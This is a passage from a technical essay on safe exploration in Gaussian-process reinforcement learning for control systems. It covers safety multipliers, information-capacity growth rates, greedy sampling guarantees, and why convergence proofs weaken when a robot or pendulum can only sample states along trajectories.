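| SEELS with random features | 1.0 | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Mean model, no exploration | 0 | 19.6% | 37.2% |

A few short exploration runs were enough to make most of these tasks safe. The method in the last row neither explored nor accounted for its model uncertainty, so the comparison supports exploring before acting and accounting for uncertainty. It doesn't show whether maximising information is better than other safe ways of exploring.

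### Objections and replies

The most informative trajectory is also the least predictable, so the information score and the safety test pull in opposite directions. If the predicted outcome is a distance m from the limit, the test requires σ ≤ m/β. One sample of that component can then give at most

½ ln(1 + m²/(β²λ²))

nats of information. For the cart, with m = 0.3, β = 2 and a noise variance of 0.001, the maximum is 1.6 nats. With a margin of 0.6 it is 2.3 nats. The best samples the learner can certify are therefore in places where f is uncertain but the predicted outcome is far from any limit. The rest has to wait until the bounds are narrower.

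A trajectory that departs from its plan still provides useful data, which *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses in its main argument. The system either reaches the informative states in the plan or deviates from the predicted path, and the deviation gives information about the dynamics. Both outcomes are safe because the policy is safe under all dynamics consistent with the data.

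Another objection is that information from deep inside the safe set may certify nothing new. If the pendulum can already swing safely to 30 degrees, a more precise model at 10 degrees may do little to make 50 degrees accessible. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, call uncertainty about the constraint "only a proxy objective" and seek information about safety directly. Their method chooses settings, such as the gains of a controller, and each evaluation is a complete run. Whether a setting is safe is a yes-or-no question with entropy

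H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the setting is unsafe. Their algorithm, ISE, evaluates the safe setting whose result would give the most information about the safety of any one setting, inside or outside the safe set.

This can change the ranking of samples. Suppose two settings have the same σ, but one is predicted to be half a standard deviation on the safe side of the limit and the other four. The entropy of whether a setting is safe is 0.62 nats for the first and 0.0004 nats for the second. For the cart's push with σ = 0.2, it is 0.25 nats. Halving σ gives 0.69 nats about the cart's position, but at most 0.25 nats of that can be about whether the push is safe.

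Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt, an algorithm that evaluates the most uncertain of the "expanders". *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) defines these as safe points whose evaluation could certify new points as safe. On 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE enlarged the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt, whose speed depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant it used. A StageOpt variant that used the GP to find expanders did about as well as ISE. ISE and StageOpt were also about equal on a cart-pole task. ISE clearly did better in nine and ten dimensions when one half of the domain was noisier than the other, because StageOpt ignores noise when choosing samples. When noise is uniform, concentrating on expanders seems to bring most of ISE's benefit.

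The interior of the safe set matters more when the learner has to drive the system to the states it samples. A swing to 50 degrees passes through 10 degrees on the way out and back, and uncertainty there widens the bounds on the rest of the trajectory. The information available at familiar states also runs out, so the learner eventually moves on. If waiting for that would take too long, the learner can use a target space beyond the safe set, as Hübotter and colleagues do.

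A more serious problem is that the safety test depends on how well the model is calibrated. Koller and colleagues write that their constraints are "as reliable as our statistical model", but their experiments use a fixed multiplier of 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. Bottero and colleagues also use 2, and note that this protects each iteration separately, not all of them together. With a multiplier of 4, roughly the value in the earlier theoretical example, the cart's bound at σ = 0.1 would be 1.1 instead of 0.9, and the push would fail the test again.

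Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined SafeOpt, the algorithm StageOpt is based on. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. They count the 2019 SafeMPC paper among these. They recommend calculating the multiplier from the collected data, which keeps the guarantee and often gives bounds not much wider than those from the rule of thumb.

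This multiplier still requires the norm bound B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that they know of no way to derive B from the usual engineering knowledge of a system. In their experiments, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the GP out of the safety test. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and noise that never exceeds a known level E. If one push gave a reading of 0.5, a push at distance d leads to at most 0.5 + E + L·d. With E = 0.05, L = 1 and d = 0.3, that is 0.85. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or detailed simulations. But this test weakens the case for maximising information, because narrowing the GP's bounds no longer shows that any new action is safe. A new action becomes available only when a nearby action gives a reading well within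 the limit.

Another approach is to correct the multiplier during the experiment. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) reports a test in which SafeOpt committed violations although its target was none, while a method that adjusts its multiplier stayed within every target rate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps a running total of violations in excess of the allowed rate and becomes more conservative when the total is too high. This suits problems where an occasional violation is tolerable, but the correction comes too late if the first violation breaks the cable.

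In the robot experiment, SEELS with random features explored only once per problem on average before it classified the route to the goal as safe, and the robot hit an obstacle in 16% of runs. Lew and colleagues attribute the low success rate to features that could not represent the true dynamics well enough, which violates an assumption of their safety proof.

Finally, a task may need only a small part of the model. A robot that has to carry a payload across a room doesn't need to know how it would spin at full speed, and every extra exploration run takes time and causes wear. SEELS limits unnecessary exploration by stopping as soon as it can certify a plan to the goal, and a score aimed at the best trajectory or a chosen region could reduce it further. The learner must still explore until the bounds along the route are narrow enough. Lew and colleagues prove that their robot can always continue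 exploring safely with high probability, but they assume that exploration will eventually make the goal reachable, as it did in their experiments whenever the task was possible.

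## Why uncertainty shrinks when any state can be sampled

To learn an accurate model, or to gain room to move safely, a learner must reduce its uncertainty wherever it may have to make predictions. If it can sample the dynamics at any state-input pair, a short proof guarantees this reduction and gives a rate for it. Sukhija and colleagues call such unrestricted sampling unrealistic for most dynamical systems, but the proofs for trajectories reuse many steps of this proof.

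### Sampling the most uncertain point

At every round, the learner samples the point where σ is largest. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, analyse this rule under the name maximum variance reduction. They use it to find the highest value of an unknown function, but one part of their proof concerns only the variance. For one component of f and a GP with noise variance λ², that part has five premises:

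1. The learner can sample any point in the domain, so it can always take the one with the largest σ.
2. It updates the model after every sample.
3. New data never raise the variance at any point.
4. The kernel satisfies k(z, z) ≤ 1, so no variance exceeds 1.
5. The information capacity γ_N grows more slowly than the number of samples N.

Let zₙ be the n-th sample. At any point z, and for every n up to N,

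σ_N²(z) ≤ σₙ₋₁²(z) ≤ σₙ₋₁²(zₙ)

The first inequality is premise 3. The second is the sampling rule, which needs premise 1. Adding up the N inequalities gives

N · max σ_N²(z) ≤ Σ σₙ₋₁²(zₙ), summed over n = 1, …, N

In other words, the largest variance never rises from one round to the next, so its final value can't be above its average.

The next step, which comes from Srinivas and colleagues, turns variances into information. The curve ln(1 + s/λ²) bends downwards, so between s = 0 and s = 1 it lies above the straight line joining its two ends:

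s · ln(1 + 1/λ²) ≤ ln(1 + s/λ²)

By premise 4, every variance in the sum lies in this range. By the chain rule, which needs premise 2, the terms ½ ln(1 + σₙ₋₁²(zₙ)/λ²) add up to the information gained, and that is at most γ_N. Therefore

max σ_N²(z) ≤ 2γ_N / (N ln(1 + 1/λ²))

Premise 5 implies that the right-hand side goes to zero, so the uncertainty also goes to zero everywhere in the domain, including at points the learner never sampled. With λ² = 0.1, the bound is 0.83 γ_N/N.

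To see how tight the bound is, suppose the domain has only ten points, all uncorrelated. The rule samples them in turn, so after 100 samples each point has been sampled ten times and has variance 0.0099. The capacity γ₁₀₀ is 10 · ½ ln 101, or 23 nats, which gives a bound of 0.19, about 19 times the actual variance. Both the bound and the variance fall roughly in proportion to 1/N.

Premise 1 can be relaxed. If the learner always finds a point with at least half the largest variance, the same proof holds with a bound twice as large. This helps in practice because a computer searching a continuous domain will rarely find the exact maximum. The proof also extends to several state components. If they share a kernel and a noise variance, they also share σ. If not, the learner can sample where the total variance is largest, and the bounds for the components are added together.

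### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Sampling the most uncertain point is a greedy rule, because it chooses the next observation that gives the most information. Finding the best set of N points is NP-hard, as Srinivas and colleagues note, and a greedy learner can miss it. For example, on an interval one length-scale long, with the squared exponential kernel and λ² = 0.1, all points are equally uncertain before any data, so the learner may well start in the middle. Its best second sample is then at one end, and the two samples give 1.88 nats in total. Sampling both ends would have given 2.22 nats.

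Greedy choice can't do much worse than this, because information about f has diminishing returns. The formal name is submodularity. Write F(A) for the information that samples at a set of points A give about f. F is submodular if, whenever A is contained in a larger set B,

F(A with z added) − F(A) ≥ F(B with z added) − F(B)

For a GP, this follows from premise 3, because the information gain from sampling z is ½ ln(1 + σ²(z)/λ²) and σ(z) is no larger after observing B than after observing A.

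Now let F* be the information from the best N points, and suppose the greedy learner has collected F(A) so far. Adding all N of the best points to A would bring the total to at least F*. By submodularity, their separate gains on top of A add up to at least F* − F(A), so at least one of them offers 1/N of that gap. The greedy pick gains at least as much. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/N of the gap, and after N picks

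F(greedy) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N) F* ≥ (1 − 1/e) F*

which is about 63% of the best possible. The argument compares each pick with every point of the best set, so all of them must be available at every step.

Srinivas and colleagues also use the guarantee to bound the capacity γ_N from above. Since σ doesn't depend on the observed values, a computer can run the greedy rule without data from the real system, and γ_N is at most 1.58 times the information gained in that run. This gives a numerical bound for a particular kernel and domain, whereas the general theory gives only growth rates.

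### How fast the information capacity grows

If the learner could always find a point uncorrelated with all its earlier samples, γ_N would be ½ N ln(1 + 1/λ²). The variance bound would then equal 1 for every N, which is no better than having no data. Premise 5 therefore requires the domain to run out of such points, and how soon that happens depends on the kernel.

The Matérn kernels are a family with a smoothness parameter ν. Small values of ν allow rough functions, and the squared exponential kernel is the limit as ν goes to infinity. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, find the rate for these kernels with a grid. Put M points along each of the d coordinates of a unit cube, so that the grid has about M^d points. The values of f on the grid are M^d unknowns. Even if the learner knew them all, some variance would remain between the grid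 points, and for a Matérn kernel it is at most a constant times M^(−2ν). With the noise variance held fixed, the number of independent features of f that N samples can pick out from the noise is then at most about

M^d + N · M^(−2ν)

Refining the grid increases the first term and decreases the second. The two balance at M = N^(1/(2ν+d)), where both equal N^(d/(2ν+d)). Integrating over noise levels then converts this count into information, which grows at the same rate for Matérn kernels.

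The first bound for Matérn kernels, from Srinivas and colleagues, was much weaker than this rate. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) found the right power of N in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, and Janz and colleagues removed the remaining logarithm. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Kernel | Srinivas and colleagues | Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny | Janz and colleagues |
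|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | (ln N)^(d+1) | (ln N)^(d+1) | (ln N)^(d+1) / (ln ln N)^d |
| Matérn | N^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · ln N | N^(d/(2ν+d)) · (ln N)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) | N^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 3 (power of N only) | N^0.71 | N^0.38 | N^0.38 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 10 (power of N only) | N^0.96 | N^0.67 | N^0.67 |

The 2020 proof assumed that the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic shapes from which its functions are built, all stay below one common bound. Janz and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has verified this assumption for either kernel. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) had already proved the Matérn rate without it, up to logarithmic factors, so the rate is not in doubt.

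Putting the Matérn rate into the variance bound gives

max σ_N² ≤ constant · N^(−2ν/(2ν+d))

For ν = 5/2 and the pendulum's three coordinates, the exponent is −5/8. Cutting the variance tenfold then takes 10^(8/5), or about 40, times as much data. With ten coordinates the exponent is −1/3 and the factor is 1,000. For the 21 coordinates of a seven-joint arm it is about 160,000. (With the 2009 rate, the factor at d = 10 would have been 10²³, so the later work on γ_N was worth the trouble.)

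These factors come from the problem itself, not just from slack in the proof. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues cite a lower bound for Matérn kernels: any method needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) samples to find the highest value of f to within ε. At ν = 5/2, making ε ten times smaller takes about 1,600 times as many samples for d = 3 and a million times as many for d = 10. The variance bound gives the same factors for a tenfold reduction in σ. The number of samples needed to learn all of f must grow at least this fast, because knowing f everywhere to within ε is enough to find its highest value to within 2ε.

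The squared exponential kernel has a much better asymptotic bound, since its capacity grows only as a power of a logarithm, but this advantage may appear only with many samples. For d = 3, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples multiplies (ln N)⁴ by 2.4, so the variance bound falls by a factor of 4.1. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the bound falls by a factor of 4.2.

The amount of data needed also depends on the size of the domain. The 2025 paper shows that for Matérn kernels the capacity grows with the radius r of the domain as r^(2νd/(2ν+d)). Together with the variance bound, this implies that the data needed for a given variance grow as r^d, in proportion to the domain's volume. Doubling the range of every coordinate therefore requires 8 times as much data for d = 3 and about 1,000 times as much for d = 10. On an unbounded domain, premise 5 fails for these kernels.

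### From variance to error

In a calibrated model the prediction error is at most β_N σ_N(z), so a small error takes a sixth premise:

6. The model is calibrated, and β_N grows slowly enough for β_N σ_N to go to zero.

The difficulty is that the usual multiplier grows with the very information that makes σ small. In the form that *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses, for a single state component, it is

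β_N = B + √(2 I_N + 2 ln(1/δ))

where I_N is the information collected so far and B is the bound on the norm of f. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 8.8 after 20 nats and 47 after 1,000 nats. (The earlier example gave about 4 for 20 nats because Koller and colleagues' formula multiplies the square root by 4λ, which was 0.4 there. Here the factor is the ratio of the true noise level to the one in the model, taken to be 1.) The multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues would be about 1,600 after 20 nats and 100 samples, so this part of the theory has improved a lot too.

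Since I_N can be as large as γ_N, the guaranteed error shrinks only as

√γ_N · √(γ_N/N) = γ_N/√N

It goes to zero if γ_N grows more slowly than √N, which is a stronger condition than premise 5. The squared exponential kernel meets it in any dimension. For a Matérn kernel, ignoring logarithms,

γ_N/√N = N^((d − 2ν)/(2(2ν + d)))

and this goes to zero only if d is smaller than 2ν. The table shows what that means for ν = 5/2.

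| Dimension d | Extra data to cut σ tenfold | Extra data to cut the bound on β_N σ_N tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 times | 10⁸ times |
| 4 | 4,000 times | 10¹⁸ times |
| 10 | 10⁶ times | impossible, since the bound grows |

A pendulum satisfies the condition, but a two-link robot arm, which has four state components and two inputs, does not. Even where the bound goes to zero, a factor of 10⁸ makes it useless in practice for real machines.

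### When the samples don't depend on the noise

Newer results relax the condition. For a learner that samples wherever it likes and follows the largest-σ rule, it disappears completely, as Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues show. The prediction at z is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights wₙ that depend only on z and on where the samples are. Its error therefore splits into two parts:

f(z) − μ_N(z) = [f(z) − Σ wₙ f(zₙ)] − Σ wₙ · (noise in reading n)

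They prove that σ_N²(z) is exactly the largest squared value the bracket can have for a function of norm 1, plus λ² Σ wₙ². The bracket is therefore at most B σ_N(z). If the weights are independent of the noise, the last sum has a standard deviation of at most σ_N(z), again assuming that the model has the noise level right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in either direction is then at most

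(B + √(2 ln(1/δ))) σ_N(z)

and the information collected no longer appears.

The largest-σ rule qualifies because the learner could list all its samples in advance. The proof covers the whole domain by applying the bound at every point of a fine grid, and the grid's size enters the result only through a logarithm. For a million grid points, with B = 2 and δ = 0.05 as before, the multiplier is about 7.9 however much information the learner has collected. The guaranteed error now shrinks as √(γ_N ln N / N), which goes to zero for every d and ν. Apart from logarithmic factors, the middle column of the table also applies to the error.

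Predictions can become biased if the samples depend on earlier readings, as they do when the learner refits its length-scales or has to drive a physical system to each sample. Suppose the true value at some point is zero. The learner takes one reading and stops if it is positive, but otherwise takes a second and averages the two. Its estimate will be too high by 0.2 noise standard deviations on average, although each reading is unbiased. With many samples the effect can be much larger. The noise in k independent directions has a total length of about √k, while its component in any one direction fixed beforehand is only about 1. In the worst case, when the choice of samples depends on the noise, much of that total length can become error in the prediction at a single point.

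Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether a better proof could remove the factor √γ_N for such learners. It can't for kernels in general. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, construct a kernel on a two-dimensional domain, and a way of choosing samples in response to the readings, for which the error at one fixed point exceeds a constant times (B + √γ_N) σ_N with probability at least 6/11. This again assumes the model's noise level is right. Their kernel was built for the purpose, and the question is still open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels. So for the kernels people use, the condition d < 2ν may reflect a weakness in the proofs.

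Even learners that react can partly avoid this problem. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) analyses an algorithm that samples wherever the upper confidence bound on f is highest. The analysis keeps the √γ_N but lets the model's noise variance λ² grow with the planned number of samples. The model then smooths its data more heavily and treats fine detail as noise, which lowers γ_N but increases the contribution from B. With a suitable λ², the average loss per sample, compared with always sampling the best point, shrinks as N^(−ν/(2ν+2d)) apart from logarithms, so it goes to zero in every dimension. The same calculation works for the largest-σ rule, since its final confidence band is no wider than the average one. For ν = 5/2, a tenfold reduction takes about 25,000 times the data at d = 3, far less than 10⁸ times, but it still takes 10¹⁰ times at d = 10.

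The Bayesian assumption that f is a random draw from the GP also avoids the problem. For smooth enough kernels, including Matérn kernels with ν above 2, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the multiplier grows only as the square root of a logarithm under this assumption, even if the learner uses earlier readings to choose where to sample. However, the guarantee holds for most functions drawn from the GP rather than for every function with a bounded norm.

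## What fails when continuous states can only be reached along trajectories

The free-sampling proof relies on the learner's latest sample having been at least as uncertain as any point z. A learner that has to drive a system to its samples can't guarantee this, because its samples lie on paths that start at the system's current state, and where those paths lead depends on the unknown f.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) considers a learner that has a task to perform. The learner plans the trajectory that would earn the most reward under the most favourable dynamics the data allow. If it can't certify that plan as safe, it gathers data about it safely, for example by following the trajectory that gives the most mutual information about the planned one. This is information about one planned trajectory, not about the whole of f. Berkenkamp expects the algorithm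 to work well in practice but calls it "difficult to analyze" in continuous spaces. To bound the lost reward, a proof has to bound the number of episodes in which the learner gathers data instead of carrying out its plan. According to Berkenkamp, this is generally possible only if the learner eventually reduces its uncertainty about the state space.

Earlier work by the same group avoided this difficulty. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, prove that a learner can explore a continuous system safely, but their rule picks the most uncertain state-input pair in a region already certified as safe. They note that the rule "implicitly assumes" that the learner can reach any state in that region, and that unreachable parts of the state space limit any real scheme. Their practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantee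 but gives up the exploration guarantee. Koller and colleagues call sampling the most uncertain pair provably close to optimal when the system can start anywhere and doesn't have to return. They make no such claim for the pendulum that runs without resets, and their main theorem covers only safety.

### Which premises survive

Two premises of the free-sampling proof still hold on a trajectory. New data never raise a GP's variance, however the learner reached the sample, and the kernel satisfies k(z, z) ≤ 1 everywhere.

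The information capacity still grows more slowly than the number of samples, provided the states stay in a bounded region. But normally distributed noise can in principle push a system anywhere, so Berkenkamp's proof uses a ball around the starting state that contains every visited state with high probability. The ball's radius hardly grows with the number of episodes, but it is proportional to T · L^(T−1), which is about 640 for a horizon of T = 20 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.2. If two coordinates are unbounded, a domain 640 times as wide has about 400,000 times the area, and with a Matérn kernel the data requirement grows in the same proportion. A real pendulum has friction and never gets near such speeds, so this increase comes from the way the proof bounds the states.

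In the episodic format, the learner no longer updates its model after every sample. The damage is limited. Let s be the sum of the T variances along a trajectory, all taken before it begins. Since det(I + K/λ²) is at least 1 + s/λ², the trajectory gives at least ½ ln(1 + s/λ²) nats. The sum s can be as large as T, so the straight line that the proof draws under the logarithm now ends at T instead of 1, which gives

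s ≤ 2T / ln(1 + T/λ²) · (information from the trajectory)

With T = 20 and λ² = 0.1, the factor is 7.5, compared with 0.83 when the learner updates after every sample. The variance bound is therefore nine times as large, but it still goes to zero.

Calibration gets harder because a disturbance in one step moves the next sampling point, so the learner can't use the smaller confidence multiplier, which requires sampling points that don't depend on the noise. The proof itself fails because it assumes that the learner can sample at any point it chooses, and here the learner can only sample states it reaches along a trajectory.

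### The corridor and the chamber

For example, a robot might be learning how it moves on different kinds of floor. Each episode starts at the same place and lasts ten steps of one metre. A long corridor leads away from the start, and the robot knows the corridor's floor well, with variance 0.001. A less familiar patch, with variance 0.05, lies next to the start. A chamber that the robot has never entered, with variance 1, lies twenty metres down the corridor. The noise variance is 0.1.

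Ten steps down the corridor give about 0.05 nats and ten samples on the patch give 0.90, so the robot goes to the patch. After about 100 samples, ten more on the patch also give only about 0.05 nats, so no ten-step plan gives more than that. From then on, the available information shrinks towards zero, while the variance in the chamber stays at 1 however many episodes the robot runs. A 21-step plan would have given 1.30 nats from the start.

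Without resets, the robot could wander down the corridor by chance until the chamber was within ten steps, but until then its score would not favor one direction over another. The same difficulty occurred in Reichel and Hirche's experiment with a mass on a spring. When known states surrounded the start, a planner with a fixed horizon learned almost nothing in most settings.

A convergence guarantee can therefore cover only the reachable set. Sukhija and colleagues count a state-input pair as reachable if some policy gives it a positive probability density within T steps. When the noise is normal, this definition includes every state, because a normal density is never zero. But noise of ten standard deviations in a given direction occurs about once in 10²³ attempts, so a state that far beyond what the inputs can reach meets the definition but is unreachable in practice.

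If we move the chamber closer, so that the robot reaches it on its tenth step with time for one sample, the trip gives 1.24 nats, nearly all of it from that sample. If we also replace the patch with a circuit of ten uncorrelated spots, each with variance 0.05, the first tour of the circuit gives 2.03 nats and the second gives 1.44. Both exceed 1.24, so the robot chooses the circuit over the chamber twice. It has then collected 3.47 nats, but the chamber, the most uncertain place within reach, is as uncertain as before. Collecting a lot of information therefore does not guarantee that the model is accurate everywhere.

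The third tour would give only 1.12 nats, so the third trip goes to the chamber. This suggests a way to repair the proof, at least for a robot that knows where its inputs will take it. Suppose that in each episode it chooses the trajectory with the most information, given the data so far. For any z within reach, some trajectory passes through z and gives at least the information from a sample there. The chosen trajectory gives at least as much. Over N episodes the total is at most the capacity γ_NT of NT samples, so

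½ ln(1 + σ_N²(z)/λ²) ≤ γ_NT / N

With free sampling, the right-hand side would be γ_NT/(NT). Sampling along trajectories makes the bound T times larger, because a trajectory may contain only one useful sample. The uncertainty still goes to zero at every reachable point, so the trajectory constraint alone doesn't invalidate the proof, provided the system starts each episode from the same state and follows the planned trajectory.

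### Routes that depend on the unknown dynamics

A system with unknown dynamics doesn't reliably follow the planned path. The robot may plan a trip to the chamber, take a wrong turn because its model is wrong, and spend the episode on floor it has already explored. The repaired proof then fails, because it relies on the information gained along the path the robot actually followed, which can be far less than the plan predicted.

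A planner can also miss a route that exists. Suppose the corridor forks, and an error of 0.01 in the robot's position at the fork decides, after amplification over many steps, whether it ends up in the chamber or in a dead end. The model's mean prediction is the dead end, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at the fork. Another sample at the fork is worth ½ ln 1.001, or 0.0005 nats. A planner that trusts its mean prediction sees no way into the chamber and almost nothing to learn at the fork, so it will leave the fork until nearly everything else has run out. The score measures how much the robot would learn about f at the fork, but what matters here is where that knowledge would let it go. (Optimistic planning deals with this by letting the learner assume the more favourable turn.)

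How far can a real trajectory stray from its plan? *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* gives a worst-case bound. If the model's one-step error is at most ε and the disturbance at most η, the deviation after h steps is at most

(ε + η) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the system together with its policy. Each step adds a new error and multiplies the old ones by up to L. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01 and no disturbance.

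| L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 73 |

For L = 1.2, the single error in the earlier pendulum example grew to 0.38 after twenty steps. Here the model is wrong at every step, and the errors can add up to a deviation of 1.87. The learner would need a one-step error of about 0.0005, roughly nineteen times smaller, to keep the deviation below 0.1. At the free-sampling rate for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and three coordinates, reducing the error that much takes about 12,000 times as much data.

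These figures are for the case where every error pushes in the worst direction. If the errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical deviation after twenty steps would be 0.58. Model errors are usually not independent. For example, a model that underestimates friction does so at every step. The actual deviation therefore often lies between the independent and worst-case values.

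This problem comes partly from the dynamics and partly from the proofs. A pendulum near its upright position amplifies small errors, but a learner can limit this by shortening its plans, replanning often or using feedback. Feedback that lowers the Lipschitz constant L to 0.9 keeps the deviation below 0.1 for plans of any length. A proof that covers every system with a given Lipschitz constant must cover the unstable ones, so some guarantees contain a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

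### Greedy choice on a path

The 63% guarantee for greedy sampling has the same weakness, because it holds only if the learner can choose any point of the best possible set at every step. On a trajectory, the learner may be unable to reach any of those points in its next step.

A robot at a junction can go left into an alcove with no way out, where the only spot to sample gives 0.30 nats on the first visit. If it goes right, the first step gives nothing, but after it comes a row of unexplored, uncorrelated rooms that give 1.20 nats each. A greedy robot goes left and collects 1.11 nats in ten steps by sampling the same spot repeatedly, while going right would have given 10.8. In 100 steps it gets 2.2 nats out of a possible 119, and the share keeps falling as the horizon grows. Diminishing returns still hold, since a second sample in the alcove gives less than the first, but the robot can't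 combine samples freely because it has to go through the first four rooms to reach the fifth.

Looking further ahead helps, but the number of possible input sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible inputs and 15 steps, there are 5¹⁵ sequences, or about 30 billion. Practical planners therefore search among a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

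Greedy choice regains its guarantee over whole episodes if the learner knows where its inputs lead and every episode starts from the same state. The learner then picks one trajectory at a time from a fixed set, just as a sensor planner picks locations. N greedy picks get at least 63% of the information from the best N trajectories. If each trajectory the learner picks is only guaranteed to be at least half as informative as the best one available, the share is at least 39%. Neither figure applies to a continuing run, where each trajectory changes the starting point of the next. In such a run, a trajectory that ends in the alcove makes all the others unavailable.

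### Why finite state spaces are easier

A learner in a finite system can return to exactly the same state, try the same input again and count the outcomes. If an input leads to a particular state in 70 of 100 trials, the estimated probability is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, and the learner needs no assumption about neighbouring states. With probability one, a noisy pendulum never returns to exactly the same angle and velocity, so the learner can try an input at most once in each exact state. It can predict what happens in a new state only from data on neighbouring states, using the kernel to relate them to the new one.

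Finiteness also guarantees that safe exploration ends. Berkenkamp gives the argument for a finite list of controller settings. Berkenkamp starts from the settings known to be safe, adds every setting whose safety follows from one of them through the Lipschitz constant, allowing for an error of ε in the measured safety margins, and repeats this with the enlarged set until nothing new appears. The result, called the closure of the starting set, is what a learner with accuracy ε can hope to certify. As long as the learner's safe set lacks part of the closure, a limited number of further samples must add at least one setting. This can happen only finitely often because the list is finite.

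*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proved guarantees for finite Markov decision processes, which are systems whose next state depends, possibly at random, on the current state and action. In these systems the learner also has to avoid states with no safe way out. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the method requires an accurate model of the system. Exploration was therefore easier both because there were finitely many states and because the model was accurate, so comparing this setting with the continuous one doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from continuous states alone. Berkenkamp writes that the analysis of a later goal-directed method for discrete spaces, from 2019, relies on the algorithm exploring the entire space in the worst case.

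In a continuous state space, the closure may never be complete. Suppose a cart at position x has a margin of 1 − x before it hits a limit, and the learner uses a conservative Lipschitz constant of 2. Knowing the margin at x then certifies the next (1 − x)/2 metres. Starting from 0, the certified region extends to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, with each round covering half of the remaining distance. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the process stops after seven rounds, at 0.99, because the next extension is shorter than the spacing. In the continuous space, it stops after six rounds if the learner ignores gains of less than 0.01.

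When the readings are noisy, the late rounds also need many samples. The margin halves each round, so the learner has to measure it twice as precisely, which takes four times as many samples as the round before. This affects a real learner as much as a proof, and in both cases it is sensible to stop a little short of the limit.

### The price of a grid

Dividing the continuum into cells would allow it to be treated as finite, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 cells per axis, the pendulum's three coordinates give a million cells, and a two-link robot arm with four state components and two inputs gives 10¹². At 50 samples per second, one sample per cell would take under six hours for the pendulum and more than 600 years for the arm, not counting the time to move between cells.

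Even on a grid, the system doesn't behave like a finite one, because the cell it starts in doesn't determine the cell it ends in. With L = 1.2 and the same inputs, two trajectories that start at opposite edges of a cell 0.01 wide can be 0.38 apart after twenty steps, which is 38 cells. To keep them within 0.01 of each other, the starting cell would have to be 38 times narrower along every state axis, which multiplies the number of cells by about 1,500 for the pendulum and about two million for the arm.

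The exploration theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses a grid, and the number of samples it requires is proportional to the number of grid points that can become safe. To see what this means, suppose all million of the pendulum's cells can become safe. Let the noise variance be 0.1, the accuracy term in their bound 0.1, the confidence multiplier 2 and the information capacity 20. The bound then comes to about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples, or 34 years at 50 per second. (In reality the capacity would keep growing with the data and make it longer.)

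The simulated pendulum needed far fewer samples than the exploration theorem calls for. After 50 samples, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one. The practical algorithm used the GP's confidence bounds, which carry information across many cells, whereas the theorem expands the safe set through the Lipschitz constant. The algorithm also used a fixed confidence multiplier of 2. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, but it suggests that the huge sample count is due more to the proof than to the pendulum.

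The computation a grid requires is also a practical problem. To certify a region, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall at every step for the system to settle. They check at every grid state in the region that the function falls by more than a margin proportional to the grid spacing. The margin covers the states between the grid points. A finer grid needs a smaller margin and can certify more, but takes more checks. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 states for the pendulum and 100 million for the arm. They say the check suffers from the curse of dimensionality and suggest a grid with varying resolution for larger systems. The check doesn't have to run in real time, since the system can keep using a certified policy in the meantime.

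### What safety adds

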